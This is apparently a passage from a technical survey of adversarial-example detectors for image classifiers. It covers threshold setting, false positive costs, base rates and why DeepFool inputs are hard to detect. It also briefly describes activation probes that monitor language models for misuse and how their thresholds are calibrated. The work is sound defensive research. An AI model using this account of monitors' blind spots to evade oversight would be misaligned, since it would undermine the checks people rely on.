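Every solution to this loses some information. Averaging each feature map, as Lee and colleagues do, discards where in the picture a pattern appeared. MACS keeps the directions that most affect a layer's output, so it may discard some of the faint signals that make the Mahalanobis score work. But the signals it keeps may be harder for an attacker to erase, because they have more influence on the label.

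## Setting the threshold and counting the lost clean accuracy

A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also loses more correct answers on clean inputs. A defender can measure this loss in a particular system, whether or not some loss is unavoidable in theory.

### Changing the classifier or rejecting its inputs

Some defences lose clean accuracy because they change the classifier itself. A detector by Grosse and colleagues, one of ten that Carlini and Wagner retested in 2017, works this way. The defender attacks every training picture, gives the attacked copies a new label, "adversarial", and trains a new network on the originals and copies. A CIFAR-10 network then has eleven classes instead of ten. Because training changes all the weights, the new network may put a clean picture of a truck in the eleventh class, or classify it as a car although the old network got it right.

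When the classifier is frozen, a detector can lower clean accuracy only by rejecting clean inputs. In *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks*, Sivamani, Sahay and El Gamal (2020) attach their detectors to a classifier with fixed weights because, they argue, defences that modify the classifier reduce its accuracy on clean inputs. They say their method avoids this trade-off. The classifier's labels do stay the same, but a clean input that the detector rejects gets no label, even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

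Freezing the classifier doesn't guarantee a small loss of clean accuracy either. Carlini and Wagner also retested a detector by Gong and colleagues, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate network to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, this design and the eleven-class design both had to reject 40% of clean pictures to catch 70% of attacks.

### Clean accuracy with rejection

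Clean accuracy with rejection is the share of all clean inputs that the detector accepts and the classifier labels correctly. If the eleven-class network gives 9,050 of 10,000 clean pictures their correct label, its clean accuracy with rejection is 90.5%. The other 950 count as losses whether the network put them in the "adversarial" class or in a wrong ordinary one.

Papers often report accuracy on accepted inputs instead, which can rise while the system becomes less useful. Suppose 1,000 customers each submit a photograph and the classifier labels 900 of them correctly. A detector then rejects 300 photographs, including 60 that the classifier got wrong. Of the 700 that remain, 660 have correct labels, so accuracy on accepted inputs rises from 90% to 94.3%. Clean accuracy with rejection falls to 66%, because the detector also rejected 240 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly.

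A reader can calculate bounds on clean accuracy with rejection, R, even when a paper gives only the classifier's accuracy A and the detector's false positive rate F. If L is the share of clean inputs that the classifier labels correctly but the detector rejects, then R = A − L.

The worst case is that every rejected input had a correct label. L then equals F, and R is A − F. In the best case, the detector rejects the classifier's mistakes first. R still can't exceed A, because rejection never corrects a label, and it can't exceed 1 − F, because the system answers only that share of clean inputs. Together:

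A − F ≤ R ≤ the smaller of A and 1 − F

If F is larger than A, the lower limit is zero.

Carlini and Wagner retested Metzen and colleagues' detector on a CIFAR-10 network with 91.5% accuracy, and the detector's false positive rate was 28%. Out of 10,000 clean pictures, the classifier therefore mislabels 850 and the detector rejects 2,800. Clean accuracy with rejection is between 63.5%, if none of the mislabeled pictures are rejected, and 72%, if all of them are. Even in the second case, the detector rejects 1,950 pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy on the accepted pictures could be anywhere from 88.2% to 100%.

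At a false positive rate of 5%, clean accuracy is between 86.5% and 91.5%. The detector now rejects only 500 pictures, and in principle the network could have misclassified all of them, in which case rejecting them doesn't lower accuracy.

### Which clean inputs the detector rejects

Where R falls in this range depends on q, the share of rejected clean inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The formula is R = A − qF. A detector that rejects clean inputs regardless of whether the classifier labels them correctly has q = A, so R = A(1 − F). For the network above, R is then 65.9% at a false positive rate of 28% and 86.9% at 5%, both near the lower limit.

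A detector can do better than this if unusual activations also accompany ordinary mistakes. When Carrara and colleagues tested neighbour agreement on OverFeat, a low threshold kept more than 98% of the clean pictures that the network had labelled correctly and removed about 10% of those it had mislabelled. A mistake was therefore at least five times as likely to be rejected as a correct answer. A stricter threshold caught about 80% of attacks but kept only a little over 90% of the correctly labelled pictures.

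How much this helps depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on 10,000 clean pictures, and the detector rejects 2% of the pictures they classify correctly and 10% of those they misclassify.

| Classifier's accuracy | Correct labels rejected | Mistakes rejected | False positive rate | Clean accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 400 | 5.2% | 58.8% |
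| 95% | 190 | 50 | 2.4% | 93.1% |

The weaker classifier had correctly labeled 23% of the rejected pictures, compared with 79% for the stronger one. The better the classifier, the closer the loss in clean accuracy comes to the full false positive rate.

A detector tuned to find attacks may also be poor at finding the network's own errors. On InceptionV3, Carrara and colleagues recognised these errors with about 80% accuracy from the activations of the final layer tested, but at that layer their method was little better than chance against the iterative attack. At the layer that worked best against attacks, they recognised errors with 69% accuracy. Many of the errors were caused by random noise that the researchers had added to some pictures, which made them easier to recognise than most errors.

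### Several chances to reject

False alarms add up when a system has several detectors and any one of them can reject an input. If each of k stages rejects a share f of clean inputs, and their errors are independent, the whole system rejects

F = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Five independent stages that each reject 5% of clean images together reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Real stages are rarely independent. If all five reject the same images, the total stays at 5%, and if no two reject the same image, it reaches 25%. A defender who wants 5% overall from five independent stages has to set each to about 1%.

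The highest false positive rates in Carlini and Wagner's retests came from their version of Li and Li's cascade, which they trained and tested on the Carlini–Wagner attack. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of attacks and rejected 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and rejected 40%. The full cascade had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, so at most 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images could get a correct label.

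These two rates don't carry over directly to Li and Li's cascade. Carlini and Wagner describe a system that rejects a picture if any stage does, but Li and Li's cascade rejects a picture only if no stage accepts it, so it can't reject more clean pictures than its first stage does. The confusion may come from the word "positive". Carlini and Wagner say the original first stage had an 80% true positive rate and no false positives, whereas Li and Li report that it accepted more than 80% of clean pictures.

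Li and Li's rule would not have solved the detector's problem, however, because it makes missed attacks add up instead of false alarms. Five independent stages that each catch 62% of attacks would together catch only 9%.

Voting is a compromise between the two rules. Sivamani and colleagues run four detectors and reject a picture if at least two of them flag it. With four independent detectors at 5% each, this rule rejects 1.4% of clean pictures, compared with 18.5% if one flag is enough. The difference shrinks if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the defender has to measure the false positive rate of the combined system.

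### When attacks are rare

Most detector tests use about as many attacked pictures as clean ones. A deployed system may receive far fewer attacks, and this changes how much an alarm is worth. If a share π of all inputs is adversarial, T is the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are clean. The detector catches 95 attacks and rejects 4,995 clean inputs, so only 1.9% of its alarms are real. Its F1 score is 0.04, whereas the same detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 0.95 in a test with equal numbers of attacks and clean inputs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

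The best threshold also changes when attacks are rare. The next table applies the three invented thresholds used earlier, with false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, to the same 100,000 inputs. The last column gives the extra false alarms per extra attack caught, compared with the row above. The first row is compared with having no detector.

| Threshold | False alarms | Attacks caught | Extra false alarms per extra attack caught |
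|---|---|---|---|
| High | 999 | 52 | 19 |
| Middle | 4,995 | 80 | 143 |
| Low | 19,980 | 94 | 1,070 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than 143 false alarms. That may be true for a system that controls access to bank accounts but is unlikely for a photo-sorting service. The share of inputs that are attacks is hard to know in advance and can jump when someone starts an attack campaign, so the defender should repeat the calculation for several plausible values.

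A system can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm only triggers a closer check. Anthropic uses this approach to stop people from extracting dangerous information, such as instructions for chemical weapons, from its language models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while the model processes a request and writes its answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which needs more computation, examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so wrongful refusals made up at most 0.05% of all queries. If the probe's alarm alone had triggered a refusal, the system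 would have refused users about a hundred times as often.

### Costs that published detectors report

Reported false positive rates range from almost zero to nearly half of clean images. Sivamani and colleagues report some of the lowest. Their classifier is a ResNet-18 that reaches 99.0% accuracy on MNIST and 93.0% on CIFAR-10. Each of their four detectors starts at a different depth in the classifier and has the same structure as the layers after that point, plus a final layer with two outputs, "clean" and "adversarial".

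The combined detectors wrongly rejected 7 to 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and 2 to 6 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, depending on the attack they were trained on. Even with 6 images rejected, clean accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 is within 0.06 percentage points of the classifier's own accuracy. The detectors caught 85.0% to 97.5% of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

These results come from favourable conditions. Sivamani and colleagues trained a separate set of detectors for each attack and tested each set only on that attack, at the same strength. For the fast gradient sign method and PGD they used ε = 0.2, more than six times the common limit of 8/255, which made these attacks easy to tell from clean pictures. The detectors also missed attacks far more often than they rejected clean pictures. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, they missed 15% of attacks and rejected 3 in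 10,000 clean pictures. A lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks while rejecting few additional clean pictures, but the paper reports only one operating point for each attack.

Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024), in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough*, report much larger and more variable losses of clean accuracy. Their detector uses a single matrix to summarise how the network processed a picture. For MNIST, the matrix has one row per class and one column per pixel, and each row adds up to that class's logit. The detector takes the entries that hardly vary among training pictures of the predicted class, counts how many are above a small cut-off in the new picture's matrix, and rejects the picture if the count is unusually low.

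The researchers applied the method to fully connected networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Out of 10,000 test pictures, the method wrongly rejected between 0 and 2,288 on MNIST and between 79 and 4,366 on FashionMNIST. The zero comes from a network with 2.5 million hidden units, which has results for only six of the 21 attacks. Many of the other attacks had not finished on the largest networks after days of computing. The next-lowest MNIST figure was 70, from a network tested on all 21 attacks.

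The variation doesn't follow the difficulty of the dataset. When the network had two hidden layers of 10,000 units, the detector rejected 70 pictures on MNIST and 2,828 on FashionMNIST. When it had five such layers, the detector rejected 2,288 on MNIST and 79 on FashionMNIST. A low false positive rate on one network is therefore poor evidence that the rate will be low on another, even with the same detection method.

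Leblanc and colleagues report the accuracy on accepted pictures and the number of rejections, so we can calculate clean accuracy with rejection. The table shows it for four of their networks.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Accuracy without detector | Clean pictures rejected | Accuracy on accepted pictures | Clean accuracy with rejection | Rejected pictures with a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
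| MNIST, 5 layers of 500 | 91.6% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 1,000 | 97.4% | 22.3% | 96.9% | 75.3% | 98.9% |
| FashionMNIST, 1 layer of 2,500,000 | 87.3% | 7.6% | 88.3% | 81.6% | 75.2% |
| FashionMNIST, 8 layers of 1,000 | 89.2% | 43.7% | 92.8% | 52.3% | 84.6% |

In the last row, accuracy on accepted pictures rose by more than three percentage points, but the share of all clean pictures answered correctly fell from 89% to 52%. The detector rejected 672 misclassified pictures and 3,694 correctly classified ones. Rejecting the same number at random would have lowered the share to 50.3%, so the detector was only slightly better than chance at picking out mistakes.

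On the two MNIST networks, the detector did worse than chance. Every picture it rejected on the first network had been classified correctly, so the result was exactly the lower limit, A − F. On the second, it rejected 23% of the correctly classified pictures but only 9% of the misclassified ones.

The loss of clean accuracy is high partly because of how the researchers chose their settings. They tried many combinations and, for most networks, picked one with a large gap between the percentage of attacks detected and the percentage of clean inputs rejected. This treats one percentage point of attacks as equal to one percentage point of clean inputs. A setting that catches 21 points more attacks and rejects 20 points more clean inputs would therefore score higher. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, that setting would stop 21 more attacks and reject 19,980 more clean inputs for every 100,000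 inputs.

The published results for two MNIST networks with different accuracies have identical figures for all 21 attacks and the same number of rejected clean pictures, 935. The second network's published accuracy can't result from the number of pictures listed as accepted, so its counts are probably a copying error.

### False alarms from harmless noise

Leblanc and colleagues include plain Gaussian noise among their 21 attacks, so rejecting a noisy picture that the classifier mislabels counts as a success. But cameras and radio links routinely add noise, and the classifier often labels the noisy input correctly. A detector that rejects such inputs discards correct answers.

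Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, studied this problem in systems where a small device runs the first layers of a classifier and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. Noise on the connection alters the activations directly. The attacker in this study also alters them directly, intercepting them and replacing them with manipulated ones without changing the picture.

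The researchers added bursts of noise to the activations of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, on CIFAR-100. Light noise left its accuracy unchanged, while moderate noise lowered it by 0.16 percentage points, severe noise by 0.57 and extreme noise by 8.3.

The detector was far more sensitive to noise. It uses a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its compressed codes. The researchers trained it on harmless activations, then measured each new input's reconstruction error and how far its compressed code was from the normal position. A simple detector that flagged inputs outside a radius around the normal values had a false positive rate of 0.4% without noise and 30.1% with it. It caught about 95% of attacks in both cases. The noise had raised the scores of clean inputs, which made the threshold too strict for them.

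Raising the threshold would bring false alarms back down, but it would also let through attacks with scores in the same range. Yousefi and Debroy instead gave the detector two additional measurements, the median reconstruction error across activations and the median distance from that median. An attack may change many activations moderately, whereas their noise comes in bursts that change a few activations a lot and the rest almost not at all. Both measurements respond much more to the attack pattern than to the noise.

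Suppose the errors for five activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Their average is 0.22, their median is 0.2, and the median distance from that median is 0.1. If a burst of noise raises the last error to 9, the average rises to 1.96, but the median and the median distance stay the same.

Under moderate noise, the AUROC at one layer of VGG-19 across five attack strengths was between 0.81 and 0.86 with all four measurements, and between 0.35 and 0.73 without the two noise measurements. The advantage shrank as the noise grew, and under extreme noise the AUROC with all four measurements was between 0.47 and 0.69. The method also depends on knowing what the noise looks like. If interference affected most activations at once, the median would rise too.

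### Choosing a threshold on clean data

These results suggest a procedure that needs no attacked pictures until the last step:

1. Decide how many false alarms the system can bear. Start from the number of inputs per day, the fallback for rejected inputs and a plausible share of attacks, and turn the answer into a target false positive rate.
2. Collect clean inputs from the place where the system will run, including its usual noise, compression and lighting. Use none that the classifier or the detector trained on.
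3. Divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
4. Run the complete system on the calibration set, with all its stages and votes, and set the threshold so that the share of rejected inputs matches the target.
5. Fix the threshold and run the test set. Count four groups: accepted and correct, accepted and wrong, rejected although correct, and rejected and wrong.
6. Report the size of the first group as a share of all clean inputs, which is the clean accuracy with rejection, next to the classifier's accuracy without the detector.
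7. Measure the true positive rate at this fixed threshold. If it is too low, improve the detector or go back to the first step and accept a higher cost. Any new threshold needs a fresh test set.

The calibration set has to be large enough for the target. With 5,000 clean inputs and a target of 5%, about 250 inputs lie above the threshold, and the true rate is probably within 0.6 percentage points of the target. With a target of 0.1%, only five do, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.04% to 0.23%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value takes roughly 100,000 clean inputs.

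Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that a monitor with no false alarms in 3,217 sessions may still have a false positive rate of up to 0.12%. By the same reasoning, Sivamani and colleagues' 2 rejections in 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.07%.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI also show how to calibrate a system that has several chances to raise an alarm. Their probe reads a language model's activations at every token (a word or part of a word) to detect help with cyberattacks. It has one threshold for the user's requests and another for the model's answers, and a single score above the relevant threshold flags the whole session. The researchers first set the two thresholds separately, then shifted both by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless sessions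 in the calibration data raised an alarm. The share of sessions flagged is what matters to users, because an alarm would interrupt their work.

With the thresholds fixed, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the main test set, close to the target, but only 0.56% of ordinary programming sessions from another source. It flagged 5.73% of 750 harmless questions about computer security, and 2.0% of them when the thresholds were calibrated for 1%. A single average would hide that security specialists get far more false alarms than other programmers. A defender should therefore break down the counts from the fifth step by type of input and by predicted label, and recalibrate whenever the classifier or the mix of inputs changes.

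## Why DeepFool inputs are hard to detect, and what tests show

A threshold that rejects 5% of clean images can catch nearly every attack or hardly any, depending on how far the attack moves the detector's score. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it should move the score less than an attack that changes the image as much as a fixed limit allows. Published tests partly confirm this, but they also show that the label change itself alters the activations in ways that some detectors catch well.

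### How a small change limits the signal

A neural network can enlarge a small change to a picture, but only up to a limit. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input:

Lip(u) = largest value of ‖u(x) − u(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of different inputs x and y

On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median change had an L2 norm of 0.26. If the network's first layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, such a change can move that layer's activations by at most 0.52. If every layer has a constant of 2, the limit rises to 8.3 after five layers and 266 after ten. The limit is therefore tight for early layers but hardly restricts late ones. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, warn that limits calculated from the layers' weights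 can exceed the true value by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

Finlay and colleagues also estimate how large a change a particular picture needs:

estimated distance = (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖

Here ℓ(x) is the classifier's loss on the picture, ∇ℓ(x) is its gradient, and ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the classifier gets the label wrong. Suppose ℓ₀ is 0.7. A clear picture with a loss of 0.1 and a gradient of length 2 needs a change of about 0.3, while a blurry one with a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of length 4 needs only 0.05. A fixed-budget attack may change both by the same amount. DeepFool changes the blurry picture one-sixth as much as the clear one, so the detector has the least change to measure in the pictures that are easiest to attack.

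DeepFool inputs are also hard to detect because they lie just past the decision boundary, where the classifier gives two labels almost equal scores. Some genuine photographs lie near the boundary too, such as one of a pickup truck taken from an angle that hides its cargo bed. If an attacked picture and a genuine one get the same score from the detector, any threshold that rejects one also rejects the other.

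### What the overlap costs

Suppose the scores of clean pictures follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve, and the attack moves the curve upwards without changing its width. Detection then depends only on the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A threshold that rejects 5% of clean pictures lies 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average. If the attack shifts scores by one standard deviation, the threshold is 0.645 standard deviations above the average score of attacked pictures, so only 26% of them exceed it.

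| Shift, in standard deviations | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | False positive rate needed to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% | 4% |

In this model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 still misses more than a third of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Lowering the threshold helps little when the shift is small. To catch 90% of attacks that shift the score by one standard deviation, the defender has to reject 61% of clean pictures.

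A detector can increase the shift by reading several layers. If the layers' scores are independent and the detector adds them, four layers with a shift of one standard deviation each give a combined shift of √4, or two, standard deviations, which raises the detection rate from 26% to 64%. The layers of one network are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller.

Real scores may also be distributed differently than the model assumes. For the attack on which Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUROC of 64.5%, the model predicts a detection rate of about 13%, but the actual rate was 2.7%. The detection rates that the model derives from AUROC are therefore rough estimates.

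### Traces of the label change

DeepFool can keep the early activations close to those of the original picture, but this doesn't hide the attack near the output. The classifier computes its logits as weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so the label can't change unless those activations move. Suppose the logit for "truck" is 3 higher than the logit for "car", and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 1.5. The last hidden layer's activations then have to move by at least 3/1.5 = 2 for "car" to catch up, however small the change to the pixels was.

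Closeness to the boundary may also make the attack easier to detect. Most clean pictures score much higher for one class than for any other, so a near tie is unusual. Kwon and colleagues built a detector that measures only the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores* (Uelwer, Michels and De Candido, 2021) tested it on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with accuracies of 93% to 94%. The table gives the share of correct decisions on clean and attacked pictures.

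| Attack | VGG19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.9% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| BIM | 85.2% | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 71.6% | 72.6% | 70.4% |

The boundary attack starts from a picture that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original while staying just past the boundary. This detector caught the boundary and Carlini–Wagner attacks best, even though they generally made the smallest changes. The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is unfair to the detector, because Uelwer and colleagues set that attack to succeed only half the time. They didn't test DeepFool, but it also stops near the boundary, so the gap would probably reveal it too.

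These results also put an upper limit on how many clean pictures lie near the boundary. If half of the test pictures are clean, 93.5% accuracy means that the detector wrongly rejects at most 13% of them. In at least 87% of clean pictures, then, the top class was far enough ahead of the others to pass. The classifier may mislabel many of the rejected clean pictures, in which case rejecting them reduces clean accuracy only a little.

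The gap is a poor signal for attacks that go well past the boundary. When Uelwer and colleagues mixed Carlini–Wagner and BIM pictures, the gap's detection accuracy fell to 67–71%. BIM often makes the classifier very confident, so its pictures probably had unusually large gaps, while the Carlini–Wagner pictures had small ones. A single threshold can't separate both kinds from clean pictures. A support vector machine that used all ten class scores reached 84–90% on the same mix.

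Dropout uncertainty is another way to detect pictures near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner found that it caught 95% of the pictures made by their attack on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST when the attacker ignored the detector. They give no false positive rate for the CIFAR-10 result. Finlay and colleagues propose the length of the loss gradient as another signal. It tends to grow near the boundary because the loss is nearly flat where the classifier is certain.

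### Tests on DeepFool pictures

Metzen and colleagues called an attack strong if it fooled the classifier on most pictures and was hard to detect. They rated DeepFool relatively strong, the fast gradient sign method weak, and BIM in between. Versions that limit the L2 size were slightly stronger than those that limit the L∞ size.

The researchers reported detectability of more than 80% for effective attacks on CIFAR-10, which should include DeepFool because it runs until the label changes. On ten ImageNet classes, detectability was at least 85% for DeepFool, but that level still allows a false positive rate of up to 30%. They had capped the change to any value at 6 out of 255 because DeepFool otherwise sometimes produced visible distortions.

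Li and Li tested DeepFool in a supplement to their paper. They made 5,000 DeepFool pictures from ImageNet, using ResNet-50 as the classifier, and trained their cascade on filter statistics from clean and attacked pictures. The AUROC was above 0.90 on 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked test pictures, and they concluded that DeepFool does not produce a fundamentally different kind of adversarial example. A defender could still miss many attacks, since an AUROC of 0.90 in the bell-shaped model corresponds to catching 57% of them at a 5% false positive rate.

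In the broadest comparison, Lee and colleagues attacked a DenseNet and a ResNet on three datasets, and used 10% of the test pictures to train each detector's layer weights. The table gives the average AUROC over the six network and dataset combinations. For the last column, the detectors were tuned on the fast gradient sign method and tested on DeepFool.

| Score | Fast gradient sign | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | DeepFool, tuned on fast gradient sign |
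|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with confidence | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All three scores did worse on the two minimal-perturbation attacks than on the two fixed-budget ones. Which minimal attack was harder to detect depended on the score, so ranking attacks by difficulty makes little sense without naming the detector.

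The results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The next table lists the Mahalanobis detector's results, the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures, and the size of DeepFool's changes. The size is the average largest change to a single value, on the paper's own pixel scale. The last column comes from Craighero and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with ENAD, their combination of three scores.

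| Network and dataset | Classifier's accuracy | DeepFool's largest change | Mahalanobis, AUROC | ENAD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.4% | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.3% | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 96.7% | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

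On both networks, DeepFool was easier to detect where it had to make larger changes. This fits the idea that a small change limits the signal, but it also fits the overlap argument, because a classifier that is right only 78% of the time probably has more genuine pictures near its boundaries. Accuracy and the size of the changes rise together, so we can't separate the two explanations with this data.

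The size of the changes alone doesn't explain how hard an attack is to detect. In other figures from Lee and colleagues, DeepFool's largest change was bigger than the fast gradient sign method's in all six combinations, and three to eight times the Carlini–Wagner attack's. Yet DeepFool was much harder for the Mahalanobis detector to detect than the fast gradient sign method, and harder than Carlini–Wagner in five of the six combinations. The fast gradient sign method changes almost every value by the same amount, which may leave a more regular pattern than DeepFool's uneven changes.

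Craighero and colleagues reduced ENAD's scores for clean and DeepFool pictures to a two-dimensional map, using the DenseNet trained on SVHN. Most attacked pictures formed a separate region, but some mixed with clean ones in a narrow band, which produced many of the missed attacks and false alarms. Others lay in the middle of the clean region, where no reasonable threshold could catch them. Such maps distort distances, but this one showed overlap even with an AUROC of 0.96.

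Sperl and colleagues' Dense-Layer Analysis detectors caught 87% of DeepFool images with a false positive rate of 16% on a plain convolutional CIFAR-10 network, and 89% with a false positive rate of 25% on a ResNet. For the fast gradient sign method, they caught 87% with a false positive rate of 19% on the first network and 86% with a rate of 24% on the second, so DeepFool was no harder to detect. DeepFool's small pixel changes may have made little difference to detection because the dense layers are near the output.

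On MNIST, the same method caught 99% of DeepFool pictures at a false positive rate of 2%. Part of the reason may be that the border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always exactly zero. Carlini and Wagner found that typical attacks make some of these pixels slightly positive. A detector can use this on MNIST but not on ordinary photographs, which have no such border.

### Early layers or late ones

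If DeepFool barely changes early activations but has to change late ones, a detector should use late layers. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Metzen and colleagues, whose detector worked best on DeepFool when attached at the deepest position they tested.

Two other studies suggest that earlier layers are useful for detecting DeepFool pictures. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at the end of each block of a DenseNet and found that earlier blocks often separated DeepFool pictures from clean ones better than the final features did. In the ImageNet test by Li and Li, the first three layers were enough to find nearly all the DeepFool pictures.

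The disagreement comes partly from what "deepest" means. At the deepest position Metzen and colleagues used, the network still has 8 × 8 feature maps, and it averages each map into a single number only later. Lee and colleagues compare earlier blocks with the final features, so a late layer before the last could be consistent with both findings.

The detectors also use the activations differently. Metzen and colleagues train a network on DeepFool pictures, and it can learn to recognize a near tie between two classes. The Mahalanobis score measures only the distance to the nearest class average. In the final layer, a DeepFool picture may lie between two classes and still be no farther from the nearest average than many clean pictures are.

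Detection can work in early layers, even though their activations can move only a limited distance, because it depends on the size of the shift relative to normal variation. For example, a shift of 0.02 is two standard deviations in a direction where clean activations have a standard deviation of 0.01. Such low-variance directions make the Mahalanobis score effective.

A difference in file format could also produce good results in early layers. If the clean pictures have whole-number pixel values and the attacked ones have fractions, a detector may learn to recognise the fractions. Li and Li don't mention rounding the DeepFool pictures in their supplement. A tester can rule this out by saving both groups in the same image format before running the detector and checking that the attacks still work.

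In Craighero and colleagues' tests on DenseNet, the best layer for detecting DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner inputs changed with the dataset, so a defender can't rely on the layer that a paper found best. By contrast, the middle layers were best against the fast gradient sign method and the last layer against BIM on all three datasets.

### Transfer between attacks

A defender may not have trained on DeepFool, so it matters whether a detector trained on another attack also catches it. On CIFAR-10, the detectors that Metzen and colleagues trained on BIM did fairly well on DeepFool. Their DeepFool-trained detectors transferred well to other attacks on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

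The depth at which each detector was attached may explain much of this contrast, because it differed between the detectors only on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's changes were capped only on ImageNet, which may also have made its images there more like those of the other attacks.

Metzen and colleagues suggest that a detector's ability to transfer from one attack to another depends on whether the two attacks choose consistently among the many changes that would fool the network. In their tests, detectors transferred best between similar attacks, such as the L2 and L∞ versions of DeepFool, and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

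Transfer can be uneven, as results for Dense-Layer Analysis show. The detection rates below are derived from the accuracies and F1 scores that Sperl and colleagues published for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Detector trained on | False positive rate | DeepFool pictures caught | Carlini–Wagner pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | Fast gradient sign | 19% | 86% | 36% |
| Plain convolutional | DeepFool | 16% | 87% | 30% |
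| Plain convolutional | Carlini–Wagner | 24% | 56% | 72% |
| ResNet | Fast gradient sign | 24% | 86% | 36% |
| ResNet | DeepFool | 25% | 89% | 38% |
| ResNet | Carlini–Wagner | 37% | 76% | 78% |

In the dense layers, DeepFool images resemble fast gradient sign method images more than Carlini–Wagner images, although DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are both designed to make minimal changes. This is probably because DeepFool's changes are larger than necessary. A defender who tests only on DeepFool could therefore believe that a detector catches minimal changes even though it misses more than 60% of Carlini–Wagner images.

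Detectors that weight several layers lose more when they are tuned on the fast gradient sign method and tested on DeepFool. For the Mahalanobis detector, tuning on the fast gradient sign method instead of DeepFool lowered the average AUROC on DeepFool from 0.88 to 0.81. Lee and colleagues report the largest drop, from 0.96 to 0.72, on the ResNet trained on SVHN. Under the bell-shaped model, the share of attacks that detector catches at a 5% false positive rate would fall from about 78% to 21%. Weights fitted to the fast gradient sign method are probably largest for the layers where its regular pattern is clearest, and DeepFool may leave little trace in those layers.

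Combining several scores doesn't solve the difficulty of detecting DeepFool inputs. When Craighero and colleagues tuned every detector on the fast gradient sign method, ENAD's average AUROC on DeepFool fell from 0.91 to 0.81. ENAD's one-class support vector machine alone scored slightly higher, at 0.83.

### Carlini–Wagner pictures from an unaware attacker

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran their attack against several detectors without adapting it to them. They rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 and trained it on images from their attack. Their best version caught 81% of attacks at a false positive rate of 28%. The same design caught 99% of images from simpler attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method.

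The 81% may understate what the design can do. Carlini and Wagner attached the detector after the first group of residual blocks, and one placed deeper in the network might have done better. They also found training difficult and sensitive to its settings, even after trying different optimisers and starting weights, which makes the design hard to rely on.

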